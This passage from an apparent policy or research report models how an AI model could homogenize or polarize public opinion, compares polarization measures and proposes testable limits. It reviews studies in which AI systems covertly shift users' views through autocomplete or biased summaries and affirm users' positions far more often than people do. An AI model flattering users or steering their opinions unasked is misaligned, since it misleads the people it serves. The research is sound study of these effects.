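Repulsion between people can also make a population easier to steer. Starnini and colleagues describe a model in which some relationships are permanently hostile. Even with a small confidence bound, the whole population eventually adopted the opinion of an external signal, which did not happen in the ordinary Deffuant–Weisbuch model.

### Voter and weighted-median rules

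The voter model, which Shirzadi and colleagues trace to a model of competition between species, allows only two opinions, 0 and 1. At each step, a person copies someone chosen at random, with probabilities given by their row of W. The probability that a person is in favour at the next step is the weighted average of the probabilities for the people they listen to, so these probabilities follow DeGroot's rule. The driver, her brother and his colleague end in unanimous agreement. If only the brother starts in favour, the chance that all three end in favour is 3/7, his influence weight.

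An assistant that always favours the charge eventually converts the whole group. But if it favours the charge in a random 80 per cent of its answers, people keep switching back and forth indefinitely, and each is in favour 80 per cent of the time on average. Personalized answers may have a different effect, since Starnini and colleagues cite work in which tailoring information to each person increased polarization in a voter model.

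Under the weighted-median rule, people move to the middle of the opinions they hear, with at most half of their total weight on either side. Only the order of opinions matters, so someone who gives equal weight to opinions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 moves to 0.3, and would do the same if the 0.9 were 1.0. Every later opinion is therefore one that somebody held at the start. If the members of a group share an opinion and each gives more than half their weight to the group, including themselves, they keep that opinion forever, whatever an assistant tells them.

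Yet a tiny weight can be decisive when the remaining weight is split evenly on either side of it. Suppose the driver, at 0.50, gives 0.495 of her weight to herself, 0.495 to her brother at 0.90 and 0.01 to an assistant at 0.80. The assistant's opinion is the weighted median, so she moves straight to 0.80. The same weight moved her final opinion by about 0.003 in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

### The same source in each model family

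The table below compares the long-run effect of one assistant whose opinion is fixed at 0.8. In each case, people's ties connect the whole group and everyone gives some weight to their own current view. Everyone also consults the assistant, except where non-users are mentioned.

| Model family | Without the assistant | With the assistant fixed at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | One common opinion | Everyone at 0.8 |
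| Friedkin–Johnsen | Lasting differences around people's starting opinions | Opinions shift part of the way towards 0.8, further if people give it more weight |
| Gradual discounting that never reaches zero | One common opinion | Everyone at 0.8 |
| Bounded confidence, assistant subject to ε | One cluster or several | Some people at 0.8, any others at least ε away |
| Bounded confidence, assistant exempt from ε | One cluster or several | All users at 0.8, non-users at 0.8 or at least ε away |
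| Biased assimilation with b = 2 | Often two camps, if similar people are connected | For people who listen only to the assistant, 1 if they start above 0.2 and 0 if they start below |
| Repulsion beyond r | Consensus or separate camps | People near 0.8 drawn towards it, people more than r away driven towards 0 |
| Voter model, with 80 per cent of answers in favour | Everyone at 0 or everyone at 1, by chance | Continual switching, with 80 per cent in favour on average |
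| Weighted median | Agreement or clusters, at opinions someone held at the start | No effect on some people, a jump to 0.8 for others |

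## Defining homogenization and polarization precisely

A collective specification needs a measure that distinguishes agreement, scattered views and opposed camps. Several exist, but they often give conflicting results. Bramson, Grim and colleagues found in *Understanding Polarization* that researchers use "polarization" for nine different phenomena, and they suggest suitable measures for each. A rule that only forbids an assistant to increase polarization therefore does not specify what a developer has to measure.

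### Five measures on three groups

Three hypothetical groups of six residents have the same average opinion on the road charge, 0.5. In the scattered group, opinions are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In the divided group, three people are at 0.2 and three are at 0.8. In the central group, four people are at 0.5, one is at 0.2 and one is at 0.8.

Variance is the average squared distance of opinions from their mean. Counting clusters requires a cut-off, and here two neighbouring opinions on the scale belong to the same cluster if they are at most 0.1 apart.

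The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed their polarization index in 1994. It assumes that people feel more antagonism towards others the further apart their opinions are, and the more people share their own opinion. If a share π_i of the population holds opinion y_i, the index is

P = Σ_i Σ_j π_i^(1+α) π_j |y_i − y_j|,

where α, between 0 and about 1.6, sets how much the size of a person's own group matters. Many empirical papers use α = 1. As *Dynamic opinion updating with endogenous networks* (2024) notes, α = 0 turns the formula into the Gini index, a measure of inequality that gives no credit for clustering.

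Disagreement across network ties is the sum of squared differences in opinion between people who influence each other. Here the six residents form a line from the lowest opinion to the highest, each tied to the next. Entropy applies to discrete views. If a share p_k holds view k, entropy is −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which is 0 when everyone agrees and rises as people spread evenly over more views.

| Measure | Scattered | Divided | Central |
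|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.117 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| Clusters | 6, spaced 0.2 apart | 2, spaced 0.6 apart | 3, spaced 0.3 apart |
| Esteban–Ray index, α = 1 | 0.065 | 0.150 | 0.061 |
| Disagreement across ties | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Entropy, in bits | 2.58 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

If the scattered group becomes the divided group, variance falls by 23 per cent, entropy falls by more than half, and the Esteban–Ray index more than doubles. The group has become both less diverse and more polarized. If the central group becomes the divided group, the average does not change, variance triples, and entropy falls, so diversity increases when measured by variance but decreases when measured by entropy.

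### Where each measure goes wrong

According to *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024), public opinion researchers typically measure polarization with variance or the bimodality coefficient. Variance always falls when opinions within each camp move closer together and the camp's average stays the same, even though this makes the camps more distinct.

The bimodality coefficient depends on the shape of a distribution but not its scale. In a large population split into two equal camps, it has the same value whether the camps stand at 0.2 and 0.8 or at 0.49 and 0.51. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) also found that the coefficient often classifies a lopsided distribution with a single peak as strongly bimodal. This error would matter on a question where most people agree and a minority trails off in the other direction.

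Cluster counts depend on the cut-off. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.25 reduces the scattered group from six clusters to one, while the central group still has three. This problem does not arise for the final clusters of the Hegselmann–Krause model because they are more than ε apart, but survey data have no such gaps.

*Measuring Political Polarization* (2015) avoids choosing a cut-off by splitting people at the midpoint, then combines the distance between the two sides' centres with how equal the sides are in size. But this gives the scattered and divided groups the same score, because in both the lower half averages 0.2 and the upper half 0.8. A simpler measure is the distance between the two most opposed people, which *A Constraint Opinion Model* (Gadducci, Olarte and Valencia, 2025) extends to opinions that leave several options open. This distance is 1 for the scattered group and 0.6 for the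 other two, but in a city of a million it would nearly always be 1, whatever the assistant did.

Although the Esteban–Ray index seems to match the idea of two camps best, it places people in the same camp only if their opinions are identical. If the divided group's opinions were instead 0.19, 0.20, 0.21, 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, hardly anyone would call the group less divided, yet the index would drop from 0.150 to 0.051, below the scattered group's value.

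Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, describe a similar failure. They start with three groups, then move the people in the middle to positions very close to the two outer groups, and the index falls for any α of at least 0.3. They show that Esteban and Ray's axioms allow other indices once people are treated as indivisible, and that squaring the distances gives the expected ranking in their example. Squaring doesn't fix the ranking of the six residents, because when no two people hold exactly the same opinion, the squared version is proportional to variance, so the scattered group still scores higher.

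A more practical repair is to sort opinions into bins before calculating, as *A Formal Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (2021) does. With three equal bins, each camp falls into one bin and the score returns to 0.150. With five, a boundary at 0.20 splits the lower camp. A specification therefore has to fix the bins in advance so that a developer can't choose them after seeing the data. Entropy needs fixed bins for the same reason, and it also ignores the distance between opinions.

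Disagreement across ties depends on who is connected to whom. If the divided group's six residents were connected in a line with the camps alternating, disagreement would be 1.80 instead of 0.36, with their opinions unchanged. If the one existing tie between the camps were removed instead, disagreement would be zero. *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (2017) gives a three-person example. Two people start at 0 and one at 1, and they follow a Friedkin–Johnsen rule. If a platform connects the two who already agree, nobody moves, disagreement is zero and variance is 0.22. If it instead connects one of them to the third person, opinions settle at 1/3, 0 and 2/3. Disagreement rises to 0.11, but variance falls to 0.07. A limit on disagreement alone would favour the first connection, which keeps people with different opinions apart.

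*SimPol* (2026), which simulates belief networks in European countries, treats such measures as complementary rather than interchangeable. Another approach is to ask experts which distributions look polarized and fit a formula to their ratings. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) reports that one such index has theoretical limitations when many people hold extreme opinions, which is where a regulator would most need it to work. For a specification, two measures seem better than one: variance to detect a loss of spread, and a binned Esteban–Ray index to detect camps.

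### Changes in people that leave the population unchanged

Every measure above except disagreement across ties depends only on how many people hold each opinion. If the people at 0.2 and the people at 0.8 in the divided group switched positions, none of these measures would change, even though each person would have moved most of the way across the scale.

*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) shows that something like this can happen unintentionally. In its model, users don't influence one another. Each user's opinion follows a Friedkin–Johnsen rule, with weight λ on their starting opinion, β on their current opinion and the rest on a recommendation. The recommender observes only a reward, which is higher when an item is closer to the user's opinion, and not the opinion itself. It recommends a random item at regular intervals and otherwise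 repeats the past item with the highest reward.

The simplest case has no further trials after the first, so each user keeps receiving one random recommendation. The user settles at

h × (starting opinion) + (1 − h) × (recommendation), with h = λ/(1 − β).

Suppose starting opinions and recommendations have the same bell-shaped distribution. If λ is close to zero, so is h, and every user ends near the recommendation they happened to receive. The overall distribution of opinions therefore looks the same as before. But the root-mean-square change in individual opinions is about 1.4 standard deviations, as large as if everyone had swapped opinions with a stranger.

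The effect is weaker when people hold on to their starting opinions. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.7, the typical person moves by 0.94 standard deviations and the population's standard deviation falls by about a quarter. A survey that measured the spread of opinions would then detect a change, though one that reported only the average would not.

Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated recommenders that keep trying new items, at intervals of 1 to 21 steps. They measured individual change as the average distance between a person's first and last opinion. They measured population change as the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average movement that would turn the first distribution of opinions into the last, regardless of who ends up where. When λ was small, individuals' opinions changed most in the settings where the population's distribution changed least, and vice versa. This pattern faded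 as λ rose. They scaled each measure by its own maximum, so the two can be compared by where they peak and dip, but not by size.

An assistant doesn't work like this recommender, and the result depends on people having little attachment to their first view. Still, the result means that a regulator can't conclude from stable polls that an assistant has had no influence. Even a monthly poll that published the whole distribution of opinions could miss the change if it surveyed new people each time. Detecting it requires surveying the same people repeatedly, with a comparison group.

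It is less clear whether such reshuffling is a collective harm. It would not change a referendum result, but many people would hold views they had picked up more or less at random, and someone who cares about how people form their opinions would object to that. A specification could cover this by limiting the average distance between each person's opinion and the one they would have held without the assistant. This is simple to calculate in a simulation, because the same people can be simulated with and without the assistant.

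### Agreement on a fact and agreement on a policy

Suppose residents disagree about how much the charge would be, and the council has published the answer. If an assistant tells everyone the correct figure and they believe it, the entropy of their beliefs falls to zero. All of the diversity measures would count this as homogenization, yet it seems to harm no one. Anyone who proposes a limit on lost diversity therefore has to explain why some agreement is bad.

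One proposal is to measure the diversity of people's reasons. Two residents may both support the charge, one because of asthma and the other because buses would run on time. If the asthma estimate turns out to be wrong, only one of them has cause to reconsider. If an assistant persuades everybody with the same argument, the number of supporters may stay the same, but an error in that argument would give all of them cause to reconsider. Reasons are hard to count, because someone has to decide whether asthma and heart disease are two reasons or one, and the reason a person gives in a survey may not be the one that persuaded them. Bad reasons also add as much diversity as good ones. A model that gives each person a single number can't represent reasons at all. The model by Gadducci and colleagues partly addresses this because it can represent conditional opinions. In their example, a person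 prefers one size of committee if it has external members and another if it doesn't.

A second candidate is the independence of people's errors. Suppose 1,000 residents estimate how much traffic the charge would remove, each with a typical error of 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. If their errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the average estimate has a typical error of 0.006. If the errors of every pair of residents have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they consulted the same source, the typical error of the average is ten times larger. Adding more people would hardly reduce it, because the part of the error they share doesn't cancel.

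But preserving independence can conflict with making individuals more accurate. Suppose an assistant cuts each resident's typical error to 0.05 and raises the correlation to 0.5. Each resident is now four times more accurate, but the error of the average rises from 0.006 to 0.035. The assistant makes the city's estimate worse if the city decides by pooling everyone's estimates, but it helps residents who use their own estimates to plan a journey. A rule that protected only independence would forbid the assistant in both cases.

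The most direct alternative is to measure accuracy, so that convergence counts as harmful only when people converge on something false. This works well for the council's published figure. But somebody has to certify what is true, and a developer or government with that job could protect its own mistakes. If everyone accepts a well-supported claim that later proves wrong, there may be nobody left looking for the error.

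These objections suggest limiting the specification by subject. They don't justify counting every loss of diversity as a harm. Whether the city should charge drivers depends partly on what residents value, so the question has no single correct answer, and measures of spread and polarization are appropriate. For factual questions with strong evidence, accuracy is a better target. Sorting questions into these groups requires judgement and can't be reduced to a formula, and people will disagree about where some questions belong.

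### Two properties in full

A testable property has to state whose opinions it covers, what it measures, how much change it allows, for how long, and with what probability. Let the population be all adults in the city, whether or not they use the assistant, and let the question be the road charge. V(t) is the variance of their opinions in month t, and V₀(t) is the variance in the same month under a stated baseline without the assistant. A limit on homogenization could then be

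P[V(t) ≥ 0.8 V₀(t) in every month from 1 to 60] ≥ 0.95.

The condition requires at least a 95 per cent chance that variance stays at or above 80 per cent of its baseline throughout the five years. The probability covers everything the model leaves to chance, such as who talks to whom and what users ask. An assistant that draws everyone a tenth of the way towards the average leaves 81 per cent of the variance, so it narrowly meets the requirement. The 80 per cent threshold is a political choice that cannot be derived mathematically.

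The rule requires a 95 per cent chance that all 60 months are acceptable. A weaker rule would require only that each month separately has a 95 per cent chance. If the months were independent, a population that only just met the weaker rule would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 60 without a breach. Real months are not independent, because opinions persist from one to the next, but the two rules can still differ greatly.

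For polarization, let E(t) be the Esteban–Ray index with α = 1 and fixed bins, and let E₀(t) be its baseline value. The property could be

P[no four consecutive months between 1 and 60 all have E(t) > E₀(t) + 0.02] ≥ 0.95.

The allowance of 0.02 is about a quarter of the difference between the scattered and divided groups. It is an absolute amount because a percentage of the baseline would allow almost no change when the population is close to agreement and the index is near zero. The rule allows a brief spike, for example during a campaign, but it covers the whole five years, not just the final state. In one simulation in *Dynamic opinion updating with endogenous networks*, polarization rose suddenly and then fell slowly to zero as everyone came to agree. A check of the final state alone would have missed that rise, even if the city had voted when the camps were furthest apart.

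The two properties rule out different changes. If the scattered group is the baseline, moving to the central group violates only the limit on homogenization, while moving to the divided group violates both limits. If the central group is the baseline, moving to the divided group easily passes the variance test and violates only the limit on polarization.

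## What has been measured about assistants and opinion

To test either property in a simulated city, a modeler needs values for the push δ and the stubbornness λ, and some idea of how opinions spread from person to person. Recent experiments give rough figures for δ and a first estimate of λ, but there is almost no evidence about how opinions spread.

### The shift after one exchange

The largest effects come from AI systems that researchers instructed to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people online how far they agreed with one of ten UK policy proposals, before and after they discussed it by text with an AI system or a person. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The AI systems moved opinions by 13.9 points out of 100, compared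 with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters and 4.7 for members of the public.

An assistant can also change people's opinions without arguing with them. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues in *Science Advances*. The researchers asked 1,485 people to write a short essay on standardized testing. Some participants saw suggested phrases from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, which they could accept by pressing tab, and their opinions moved towards that side. Opinions also moved towards the side the suggestions favoured in a second experiment, with 1,097 people and other topics, for which the researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier.

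Both situations differ considerably from asking an assistant an ordinary question. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) came closer in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They gave 1,912 Americans summaries of two historical events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 over the teaching of minority cultures. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others read factually accurate ones written by GPT-4o. Everyone then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

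The table converts the results to the 0-to-1 scale. A scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, so a shift of 0.1 on it becomes 0.025.

| Experiment | Contact with the AI system | Size | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A conversation with a system told to persuade | 11,543 conversations | 0.139 |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | An essay written with one-sided suggestions | 1,485 people | Just under 0.125 |
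| Shu and colleagues | Two summaries with a deliberate liberal framing | 1,912 people | 0.05 |
| Shu and colleagues | Two summaries with no instruction to take a side | 1,912 people | 0.025 |

The first figure is probably far above the effect of an ordinary answer. In earlier experiments with 76,977 participants, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that training a system to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and that the choice of instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also tested chatbots that were told which side to argue. These experiments measure what a system can do when someone wants it to persuade. Setting a limit on the effect of ordinary use requires measuring an assistant that nobody has told to take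 a side.

The persuasive effect of AI systems also depends on how much they write. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to messages of about 50 words at a human typing speed, the effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had received extra coaching. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

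The last row of the table is the most relevant to everyday use but also the least certain. The difference from Wikipedia was statistically significant across all readers, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a Bayesian analysis moderately favoured no effect in each group. Shu and colleagues tested one model on two events and measured opinions only once, straight after reading. Wikipedia and GPT-4o left readers 0.025 apart, but the comparison can't show which source is closer to neutral.

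*How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, a UC San Diego study of shopping, similarly reports that customers were 32 per cent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries changed the review's sentiment in 26.5 per cent of cases, although nobody had asked the chatbot to promote the product. Buying a product is very different from changing one's mind about a policy, so the study supports the existence of unintended influence more than it supports any particular value of δ.

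It is unclear whether telling people about a bias protects them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the chat that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 UK issues tested, by at least 2 points on each. The estimates for single issues are partly based on the overall average, so they agree with one another more than 60 separate tests would. An assistant with an unintended lean would have no persuasive instructions to disclose. In the writing experiments, warnings made no difference. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that they had cautioned people before and after and "nothing helped". Most participants in those experiments considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced, so user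 complaints would be a poor way to detect a lean.

### How much of the shift lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI systems' effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but it covers a longer period than earlier studies, which stopped at one or two months.

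A follow-up lets us estimate λ. If the shift shrank by the same proportion every week for ten months, the median interval, then λ is about 0.04 a week and the ceiling δ/λ is about 23 times the weekly push. Across the confidence interval, the ceiling ranges from 13 to 32 times the weekly push. A push of 0.01 a week would move a user by about 0.21 in a year.

The same data are also consistent with six sevenths of the shift disappearing within days and the rest permanently changing people's starting opinions. Weekly pushes of 0.01 would then add up to only about 0.08 in a year. But the total would keep growing without limit, reaching about 0.38 after five years, compared with 0.23 under steady decay. Only surveys of the same people at several dates could distinguish between these two possibilities.

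Both calculations assume that the fiftieth conversation shifts someone's opinion as much as the first. That seems unlikely if the assistant repeats the same arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future work.

### Answers far from the user's own view

In bounded-confidence models, an assistant's influence depends on whether people ignore it when it disagrees with them strongly. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of those who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. This is hard to reconcile with a small confidence bound. But some of these opponents may have started close to the midpoint, and all of them were in a paid study, where walking away from an annoying answer is less natural than at home.

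History summaries with a deliberate liberal framing moved conservative readers about as much as liberal ones, which resembles a constant push. Those with a conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives, as a confidence bound would predict. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with the model's own tendencies and produced a weaker text. A single ε for all assistants and topics therefore looks unrealistic.

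*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* measured more directly how much weight people give an AI system, though on a question far from politics. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33 per cent of the trials where the system disagreed and 0.3 per cent of those where it agreed. In a voter model, this would give the system a weight of about one third. Few people have convictions about a set of faces, so they could give the system much less weight on a political question such as a road charge.

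### Evidence for a common lean

If every assistant leaned the same way, switching between them would not protect a population from that lean. The broadest test so far is a piece of journalism, Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, March 2026), which found that all the chatbots it examined nudged simulated users away from the most extreme positions. According to Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left*, each chatbot discussed 61 topics from a large American survey with these users, half of whom had personas based on real Americans' beliefs and half of whom gave no hint of their politics.

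UnHerd (2026) notes that Burn-Murdoch places ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on the centre-left and Grok on the centre-right. All of them pulled users towards the middle. UnHerd's article calls the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science. The reliance on simulated users is a serious weakness, because a language model playing a partisan may be easier to persuade than a real one. Random variation in the answers also looks like moderation among extreme users, because someone at the very end of a scale can only move inwards. A convincing test would have to show that people elsewhere on the scale don't drift outwards to the same extent.

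Other evidence describes the models' answers but doesn't show how they affect readers. In supplementary tests by Shu and colleagues, GPT-4o framed a wide range of similar historical events in a liberal way by default. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, cite research in which models asked for opinions tended to reproduce the views of Western, liberal, well-educated and wealthy men. They attribute this to training data that overrepresent dominant groups and to training methods that favour frequent patterns. Companies that use similar data and methods would probably produce models with similar leanings, whether or not they intended to.

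### Evidence for mirroring

A study published in *Science* in March 2026 found that 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 per cent more often than human respondents did, according to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. Participants trusted the agreeable answers more, were more likely to return to the models that gave them, and often described those models as objective or fair. Competition for users could therefore favour mirroring even if no developer intends it.

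An assistant that exactly echoes a user's opinion only slows changes in that opinion, so agreement alone doesn't polarize anyone. In the experiment with faces, almost nobody changed an answer that the system had agreed with. Polarization requires the assistant to exaggerate the user's opinion, and counting how often models agree with users doesn't detect exaggeration. In Burn-Murdoch's simulation, committed partisans on both sides moved towards the centre on average, even when the chatbots knew their politics, which is some evidence against exaggeration.

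A pull towards a common point and an exaggerating mirror have opposite effects on the spread of opinions. Suppose an assistant moves each user a fraction a of the way towards a common point T, and also pushes them away from 0.5 by a fraction m of their distance from it. A user at x moves to

x + a(T − x) + m(x − 0.5).

The difference between any two users is then multiplied by 1 − a + m. If a is larger than m, opinions come together, and if m is larger they spread apart. (A constant push that is equal for everybody does neither.)

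If a and m are equal, their effects on variance cancel. With T = 0.6 and both fractions at 0.05, users at 0.3 and 0.7 move to 0.305 and 0.705, and everyone else also moves up by 0.005. The average therefore keeps rising without breaching the limit on homogenization. The balance between the two effects may also differ between users. An assistant can exaggerate only the views it can infer, so people who reveal their politics might move apart while those who reveal nothing move together. An auditor would have to test the two groups separately, since the average effect across both could be close to zero.

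### Evidence on diversity

Sourati and colleagues argue that LLMs are making language, perspectives and reasoning more uniform. Their opinion piece reviews other people's research and contains no new data. Much of the research it cites on language concerns finished texts. When LLMs polish Reddit posts, news articles or personal essays, for example, the results become more alike in complexity, and the author's politics, personality and age become harder to predict. They concede that some standardization helps people coordinate and communicate.

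Similar writing is weak evidence of similar opinions. Two residents could send the council equally polished letters about the road charge and still vote on opposite sides. But opinion models usually assume that people respond to the views others express, so a tool that hides how strongly people disagree could change how opinions evolve, even if it doesn't directly change anyone's private view.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a possible cause of lost diversity. Models learn from what people believe, people then learn from the models, and each side treats the other's views as independent evidence even though they partly reflect its own. In the mathematical version, N − 1 users and one assistant estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, every user combines a little new evidence with the assistant's view, without talking to other users, and the assistant combines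 the views of all the users.

Let u be the trust the assistant places in each user, and v the trust each user places in the assistant, where 1 means considering the other's view as reliable as one's own. Confidence the assistant passes to its users comes back to it two steps later, multiplied by (N − 1)uv. If this product is greater than 1, this confidence grows exponentially, while the real evidence grows only in proportion to time. New evidence soon counts for almost nothing, and early errors become permanent. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on the true value if the product is at most 1, and never does if it is greater.

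With 100 users, the product passes 1 once u and v are both above 0.1. Even hundreds of millions of users would not guarantee lock-in, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, trust tends to shrink as a group grows. If the assistant trusted all its users together only as much as one fully trusted person, (N − 1)u would be 1, and lock-in would require v to be above 1, meaning that users would have to trust the assistant more than themselves. Whether the theorem's condition for lock-in is met therefore depends on how strongly training makes a model follow its users' opinions, which the paper does not measure.

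The paper's simulation used 100 agents and one authority, all run on the same small language model. The authority read the agents' views and announced a summary, and the agents then revised their opinions. The agents started in two camps on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg and held nearly the same opinion after 200 rounds. The result illustrates the mechanism, but the researchers had told the agents how far to trust the authority, and copies of one model may converge more readily than people do.

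Qiu and colleagues also looked for the effect in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower. In other cases the range grew over time, possibly because people had found more uses for the models. A feedback loop could explain the sudden falls, since each new version had learned from more recent human data. So could a change in who used the service or what they used it for, since a version better at programming would attract more programmers. The messages also show what people want done, which is often unrelated to what they believe. This is some of the only evidence from real use, but it doesn't yet measure opinion.

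### Reasons to expect a small effect

The main sceptical argument is that people rarely discuss politics with assistants, as Zu's count of conversations suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues add that 14 minutes of sustained argument is hard to reproduce outside a paid study, and that the amount of content people see varies far more than the persuasiveness of each piece.

A rough calculation supports them. It uses the push of 0.025 from ordinary summaries and a ceiling of 23 times the weekly push, and assumes that everyone in the city uses an assistant. If one user in a thousand asks about the road charge each week, the average push is 0.000025 and the city's average opinion moves by about 0.0006 in the long run, far below a limit of 0.02. If every user asks about it once a month, the average moves by about 0.13. The frequency differs by a factor of more than 200 between these cases, while the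 shifts in the table differ by a factor of less than six. A regulator should therefore want to know first how often people ask, and the companies that run assistants are in the best position to find out.

Sceptics also point to competing sources and to the fading of effects, but these arguments overlap. Newspapers, campaigns and friends pull people back towards their earlier views, and the decay measured over ten months already includes that pull. Subtracting more for competition would count it twice. A better argument is based on what the assistant replaces. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, much political advocacy is selective or misleading, so a driver who consults an assistant instead of a campaign leaflet may end up with a less biased view.

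Political use of assistants is low, but it could change much faster than human stubbornness does. Low use is therefore a better reason to doubt that assistants have already shifted public opinion than to predict that they won't.

### From users to everyone else

None of these experiments followed the people participants talked to afterwards. How far a shift spreads from users to non-users is the largest gap in the evidence, and it also affects the estimate of λ. When a participant drifts back towards her old opinion, part of the drift may come from her own attachment to it and part from friends who never had the conversation. Those friends are also being pulled towards her new view. If the whole population used the assistant, her friends would have shifted too and would no longer pull her back.

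Suppose that in a large and balanced network, people's weekly averaging gives 98 per cent of the weight to their own current view and 2 per cent to other people's. To match the measured decay, λ then has to be about 0.024 instead of 0.043. Even that small weight on other people's views nearly doubles the ceiling for the population, from 23 to about 42 times the weekly push. There is also no measurement of whether people who consult an assistant talk less to their friends.

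Measuring the spread would be difficult but perhaps not impossible. Suppose the driver has one persuasive conversation, as strong as those in the experiments, and her brother gives her opinion all of the 2 per cent weight he reserves for other people's. His opinion would rise by at most about 0.024, a sixth of her initial shift, after roughly five months. If opinions had a standard deviation of 0.25, a researcher would need about 1,700 pairs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. If the brother divided the 2 per cent equally among ten people, the rise would be a tenth as large and the researcher would need about 170,000 pairs in each group.

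## What the population would have believed without the assistant

The total effect of an assistant is the population's average opinion with the assistant minus the average at the same date under a stated alternative, called the counterfactual baseline. Effects on variance or the Esteban–Ray index are defined the same way. In *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025) write the total effect as μ(1) − μ(0), the average outcome when everyone receives a treatment minus the average when nobody does.

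Only one of the two averages, with the assistant or without it, can ever be observed. In a drug trial, the placebo group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated patients, because one patient's tablet doesn't change another patient's blood pressure. People who don't use an assistant may not show what users would have believed without it, because a person's opinions can depend on who else uses it. Even 20 people can be divided into users and non-users in more than a million ways, and each division could produce different opinions, but only one can be observed.

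A city's opinions would have changed even without the assistant, so comparing them with its past opinions does not reliably measure the assistant's effect. The comparison can even get the direction of the effect wrong. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) cites a result that connecting friends of friends on a social network can reduce segregation compared with the original network, yet increase it compared with a network that kept growing through random ties.

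### Why an ordinary trial misleads

Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Bhadra and Schweinberger distinguish two routes. In spillover, the driver forwards the assistant's answer to her brother, while in contagion she tells him only what she now thinks. A survey at a single date can't separate contagion from a shared cause, such as a newspaper both siblings read.

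Suppose a random half of a large city uses the assistant, with δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.2, and everyone listens equally to everyone else. The average push is 0.005, so the city's average opinion rises by 0.025 in the long run. Non-users receive no push, but they give a weight of 0.8 to the opinions of others, which have risen by 0.025 on average, so they end 0.02 higher. Users also receive the push, so they end 0.03 higher. A trial that compares the two groups finds a difference of 0.01. If everyone used the assistant, the average would rise by δ/λ, or 0.05.

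In a model of contagion that Bhadra and Schweinberger discuss, applied to this city under full deployment, the total effect is 0.01 from the assistant directly, plus 0.008 through the people someone listens to, plus 0.0064 through the people those people listen to, and so on, adding up to 0.05. The trial misses everything after the first term, because users and non-users listen to the same people and the later terms cancel when a researcher subtracts one group from the other. The error is smaller if people rely more on themselves. If they give half of the weight they share out to their own current opinion, the trial measures 0.017, and if they listen to nobody else, it measures the full 0.05.

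*A Design-Based Minimax Theory for Network Experiments* (2026) separates the effect of treating everyone from the effect on someone who is the only person treated. In this city, these effects are 0.05 and 0.01. A driver who gives up the assistant while everyone else keeps it still ends 0.04 higher than if nobody had used it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model something similar with a Friedkin–Johnsen rule, in which people who ignore a recommendation are still influenced by friends who followed it. Some of their users also click less often once their opinion has drifted too far from its starting point. If users of assistants behave like this, a short trial could overstate the long-run effect because it would end before they cut back.

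### Designs that try to recover the total effect

According to *Experimenting with Networks* (2025), researchers must be confident either that influence is local enough for the network to contain many nearly independent neighbourhoods, or that it follows a specific form with some unknown parameters to estimate.

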